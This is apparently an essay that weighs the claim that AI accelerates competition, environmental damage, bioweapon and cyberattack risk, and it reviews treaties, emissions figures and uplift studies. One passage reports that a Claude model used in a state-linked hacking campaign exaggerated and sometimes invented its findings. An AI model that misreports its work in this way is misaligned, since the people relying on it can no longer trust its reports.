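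Governments are competing too. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, President Trump had accepted some regulation by March 2026, but the goal was still American "dominance" in AI. In October China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, one of the companies in the race, complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that hopes for AI, rather than worries about its risks, now drive many political decisions.

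This evidence shows that rivalry speeds up AI, but Schmachtenberger's claim also requires that AI speed up rivalry. His clearest example is high-speed trading, where a person without software can't compete, so every firm has to buy it. He also cites drones filling the Taiwan Strait as something that exists now, but this was an American plan for what to do if China attacks. The claim that AI intensifies rivalry is well supported in some markets and plausible in war, where a country that kept humans in charge of every decision might react too slowly to survive.

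### Attempts to slow it down

In 2024, Hagens asked Schmachtenberger whether the public would be like gnats to the AI industry even if 95 percent of people understood the danger. Schmachtenberger said this was not yet true but soon would be. He added that if 95 percent of people wanted to end the race and worked hard at it, a small minority could not keep it going.

In November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

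Britain has proposed a broader agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office set out the plans in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and Britain will pursue them during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 is a suitable forum because it includes both the United States and China. But the compact is still only a proposal, and nobody has said what would happen to a country that broke it.

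Having few parties involved helped past agreements, and few companies can train the most advanced AI systems. Verification is harder, because satellite images can reveal a large data centre and a power company's records can show how much electricity it uses, but neither the images nor the records show whether the machines inside are forecasting the weather or training a dangerous model. An agreement would therefore need inspectors, or chips that record their own activity.

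A substitute would also help. On The Great Simplification (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says that people could get all the economic benefits from narrow systems, each very good at one thing, such as curing a particular disease. He adds that "Not doing things is very easy". Not building general systems would be easy if narrow ones were as valuable, since in the earlier model of a race, a selfish actor switched to a clean alternative worth nearly as much as the dangerous one. But companies are spending so much on general systems because they expect them to be worth more.

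Kokotajlo and colleagues have proposed a more detailed plan for delaying superintelligence, "Plan A", which a Lawfare podcast discussed in August 2026. Robert Wright, who wrote *Nonzero*, called the race dangerously destabilizing on another Lawfare podcast that June and said he preferred "global governance" to a world government. Schmachtenberger wants much the same. None of these efforts has yet visibly slowed anyone, so for now the evidence favours his view that rivals will keep racing.

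### Data centres, mines and growth

*Silicon Dreams and Carbon Nightmares*, The Great Simplification's summary of the 2024 conversation, describes AI's present course as leading to ecological destruction. Schmachtenberger divides the damage into three circles. The innermost is what AI itself uses, including electricity, water, metals and land. The next is the help AI gives to industries that extract and pollute. The outermost is the growth AI causes in the whole economy. He thinks the innermost circle matters least, though people pay the most attention to it.

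In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of all electricity used, and would use about 945 by 2030. Schmachtenberger says that data centres use more energy than all but 16 countries, which is about right for electricity but not for energy as a whole, most of which people use as fuel. AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use. Alex de Vries-Gao (2025) estimated that AI systems were responsible for 33 to 80 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, at most about 0.2 percent of the world's emissions from fossil fuels.

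The strain can be much greater in some places. Data centres used about a fifth of Ireland's electricity in 2024 and about a quarter of Virginia's in 2023. Schmachtenberger points out that when supply can't keep up, prices rise and poorer households suffer most.

The second circle works through projects that are almost profitable. Suppose a metal sells for $100 a tonne and a certain deposit costs $105 a tonne to mine, so nobody mines it. If AI cuts the cost by 10 percent, to $94.50, a company clears the forest above the deposit and starts mining. Oil companies use AI this way to interpret underground surveys. In 2019 ExxonMobil said that a partnership with Microsoft could raise its production in Texas and New Mexico by up to 50,000 barrels a day. Burning that much oil and gas for a year would release roughly 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, nearly half of the emissions Microsoft then estimated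 for its entire business. The net increase would be smaller, because some of that oil would replace oil from elsewhere.

Bendell's *After the Alarm* gives an odder example, in which energy-efficient AI helps to produce oil. The oil company Saudi Aramco has switched to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save energy. By one analysis, DeepSeek needs only 2 to 10 percent of the energy that leading American systems use.

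Schmachtenberger thinks AI does so much harm in this circle because companies don't pay for the damage they cause. His example is PFAS, a family of chemicals that hardly break down. He says their makers earn perhaps $30 to $40 billion a year, while removing each year's new PFAS from the environment would cost about $16 trillion. Removing a pollutant can cost far more than the harm it does, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. But companies certainly leave others to pay for a large part of the damage, and cheaper extraction makes that part grow.

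The third circle is the most speculative. Schmachtenberger relies on a relation that the atmospheric scientist Tim Garrett proposed, in which the world's energy use stays proportional to the sum of all its past economic output. He then cites predictions that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, will be worth $10 trillion and Tesla $25 trillion. These figures are stock market values rather than economic output, and they can rise without any increase in energy use.

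Still, even modest growth from AI could add more emissions than the data centres do. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add only about 1 percent to American output over ten years, while Goldman Sachs had predicted a 7 percent gain for the world. The table applies both figures to the whole world at today's emissions per dollar. It compares the results with estimates of the emissions AI might save, one from the IEA and one from a 2025 study of electricity, food and cars by Nicholas Stern, Mattia Romani and colleagues.

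| What the estimate covers | Million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year |
|---|---|
| AI systems in 2025 (de Vries-Gao) | 33 to 80 |
| Electricity for all data centres, about 2024 (IEA) | 180 |
| Electricity for all data centres in 2035 (IEA) | 300, or up to 500 with faster growth |
| A world economy 1 percent larger | About 380 |
| A world economy 7 percent larger | About 2,700 |
| Savings by 2035 from wide use of existing AI (IEA) | About 1,400 |
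| Savings by 2035 (Stern and colleagues, all greenhouse gases) | 3,200 to 5,400 |

Schmachtenberger is probably right, then, that growth matters more than data centres. But the table doesn't show whether AI will raise or lower emissions overall. The savings are what AI could achieve if people used it well, and the IEA says that nothing currently guarantees that they will. The growth figures assume that an extra dollar of output pollutes as much as today's average dollar, which overstates emissions if much of the growth comes from software and the electricity comes from new solar plants.

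Satellite monitoring of methane shows how AI's actual savings can fall short of its potential. Schmachtenberger accepts that AI can find gas leaks by analyzing sensor data. The UN Environment Programme uses AI to look for large methane leaks in satellite images, then alerts the government or company responsible. In 2024 it reported that only 1 percent of its alerts had received a substantive response, and a year later the figure was 12 percent. Those responsible often had little reason to fix the leaks.

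### Whether efficient AI uses less

In *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (2025), Sasha Luccioni, Emma Strubell and Kate Crawford argue that companies and researchers focus too narrowly on the energy each AI task needs. Cheaper AI leads people to use more of it and to put it into products that didn't need it before. It can also change what people buy, how they travel and how often companies replace their hardware. The paper gathers reasons to expect a rebound but does not measure its total size.

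Google said that the energy used by a typical text prompt to its Gemini model fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025. At that rate, the same number of prompts would use 97 percent less energy. Yet electricity use at Google's data centres rose by 27 percent in 2024. Efficiency has not stopped total use from growing, but this doesn't prove rebound, because most of that electricity went to other services, and people might have used Gemini more even without the savings.

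In 2024, Schmachtenberger proposed legal limits on how the gains are used. For example, countries would have to close a megawatt of fossil power for every new megawatt of renewable power. Hagens objects that renewables could not physically replace everything at the present scale, so people would also have to want less. Something close to Schmachtenberger's rule already exists in the European Union, which limits total emissions from its power stations and heavy industry and lowers the limit every year. If AI makes a factory covered by the limit more efficient, the factory can use the savings to produce more, but total emissions can't exceed the limit. Emissions under this scheme have fallen by about half since 2005, while the states and companies in it have kept competing.

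AI's own footprint is well documented and still small worldwide. AI helps oil and mining in particular cases, but nobody has a good estimate of how much it helps overall. AI could plausibly make the overall damage worse where no limit applies, but there isn't evidence that it will do so in general.

### Biological weapons

Schmachtenberger expects AI to put destructive skills within reach of people who lack them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those tests did not establish that the models would help, so the controlled studies matter.

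In an early study, OpenAI (2024) recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, and gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone worked on written questions about creating a biological threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with it averaged 0.25 points higher, but these differences could have been due to chance.

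A year later, in May 2025, Anthropic reported a larger gain in a trial where small groups had up to two days to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and people who also had a version of Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work, which is harder than planning it. Hong and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt harmless tasks of the kind needed to work with viruses. They randomly assigned some to use AI and the rest to rely on the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 percent). With so few completions,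 the trial could have missed even a fairly large effect. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the best estimate of its advantage was a factor of 1.4, with a range that included no advantage.

Hands-on skill was therefore still a serious obstacle in mid-2025. But the models in that trial are more than a year old, so the result is weak evidence of how much newer ones can help a novice, or an expert who already has the skill. In another 2025 test, OpenAI's o3 model answered 44 percent of practical virology questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities.

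AI can help the defenders too. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported that AI-designed variants of dangerous proteins could get past the software that companies use to check DNA orders. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and they withheld the sensitive details. AI has plausibly brought a catastrophic biological attack closer, but this has not yet been shown. Because the clearest proof would be an attack, a government that waited for proof would be taking a great risk.

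### Cyberattacks

The evidence on hacking is much stronger. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations, and that a few of the attacks succeeded. The model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though it also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them.

CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that a year later Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September 2026. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

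These attacks spread for the same reason as the mines. A criminal who would not spend a day attacking a small business may have an AI agent do it in an hour. When attacks take less effort, they reach victims whom nobody bothered to attack before, even if the most dangerous attack possible is no worse than it was.

Defenders use the same tools. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). One fix can protect millions of sites, but only after their owners install it, and an attacker needs just one unpatched site. By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but there were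 no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

Automatic repair may help close that gap. In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military research agency, AI systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted in real software, and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. AI speeds up attacks, but nobody has shown that it helps attackers more than defenders in the long run. In the meantime, a hospital that can't afford to update its computers could suffer badly.

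### Whether "accelerant" says too much or too little

Some people think the word understates the danger. On The Great Simplification (2025), Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the AI industry to an airline whose plane has no landing gear. The crew plans to build it during the flight and gives itself an 80 percent chance of success. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Soares says nobody knows how close AI is to a sudden jump in ability. A chimpanzee's brain is very similar to a human's, but only humans built a civilization, and an observer of early primates could hardly have predicted when that would happen. AI might make such a jump once it can do AI research.

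If Soares is right, whether a superintelligent AI shares human goals matters most, and faster mining is a minor concern by comparison. The two views also lead to different policies. Yampolskiy's plan to build only narrow systems would deal with most of the danger Soares describes but little of the danger Schmachtenberger describes, because software that finds oil or selects targets is already narrow. Both dangers could be real, and Schmachtenberger accepts that a runaway AI is possible. But calling it one risk among many leaves out its size, and Ord estimates that it is greater than all the other risks combined.

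Others think talk of catastrophe overstates the danger. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’*, a response to Coxon's resignation, Merchant (2026) says flatly that AI will not exterminate humanity and that what technology companies are already doing is bad enough. This view is compatible with AI accelerating ordinary harms.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the most careful version of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish inventing better AI from making useful products, and both from changing how organizations work, which takes time. Electric motors took about 40 years to transform factories, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize their workers. Hospitals, banks and power companies have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly, since mistakes there can ruin or kill people. One study the paper cites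 found that 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

They also question the idea that caution is always a disadvantage in a race. Safety can be an advantage when customers and regulators can see who is being careless. The self-driving car company Waymo moved carefully and now leads its industry, while Cruise closed its taxi business after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

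The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are a good reason to expect the third environmental circle to grow slowly, because it depends on whole industries reorganizing. They are less reassuring about cyberattacks, because a criminal gang doesn't need a safety review, new buildings or anybody's permission, and can adopt a new model in an afternoon. AI companies can adopt their own products almost as fast. The delays hold back responsible users more than irresponsible ones, which may be the best argument that AI speeds up harm before it speeds up repair.

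AI might also help people cooperate. In 2024 Michael Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a model that read people's opinions on divisive political questions and drafted statements the group could accept. Participants preferred its drafts to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. Schmachtenberger hopes for something similar on a larger scale. He says that democracy needed the printing press, and that a wiser system of decision-making will need computers. Getting rivals to agree to a treaty is much harder than finding common ground among volunteers in an experiment, but AI could make it easier to draft compromises and check compliance.

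The safety researcher known as Davidad is fairly relaxed about misaligned AI but still worries about competition. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he puts the chance of doom below 5 percent. The remaining dangers on his list include solar farms competing with food crops for land, biological misuse, and a military first strike with an untested weapon. In most of these disasters, AI does what somebody wants, which is what Schmachtenberger would expect.

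### What acceleration would prove

Hagens includes AI in his own theory, describing it in The Great Simplification's *A Country of Geniuses* (2026) as the superorganism "building its own cognitive layer" to go with its fossil-powered muscles. The Consilience Project says on its website that the idea of the metacrisis may be seen as a "unified theory" of the present world. If AI does speed up rivalry, depletion and destructive power together, that might look like strong confirmation of both theories.

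Finding that AI speeds up all three would confirm very little, because economists expect much the same of any general-purpose technology, meaning one that improves a wide range of activities. Electricity helped people make weapons, dig mines and compete with one another, but it also lit hospitals and ran refrigerators for vaccines. Ord, Bostrom and Kemp could all accept that AI speeds up Schmachtenberger's three generator functions while rejecting the claim that these are the root of every risk.

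Suppose someone thinks catastrophic risks are equally likely to share a few root causes or to be mostly separate. If they share root causes, AI has a 95 percent chance of speeding up all three. If they are separate, the chance is still 90 percent, because AI speeds up nearly everything. Seeing AI speed up all three should then raise that person's belief in shared root causes only from 50 to about 51 percent.

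A better test would look for something that the rival theories don't predict. If competition makes AI dangerous, we would expect companies to test their models less thoroughly when a rival is about to release one, and more thoroughly when they are well ahead. Companies have records of how many days they spent on safety tests and what their competitors were doing at the time, which could show whether this happens. Governments could require companies to hand over these records.
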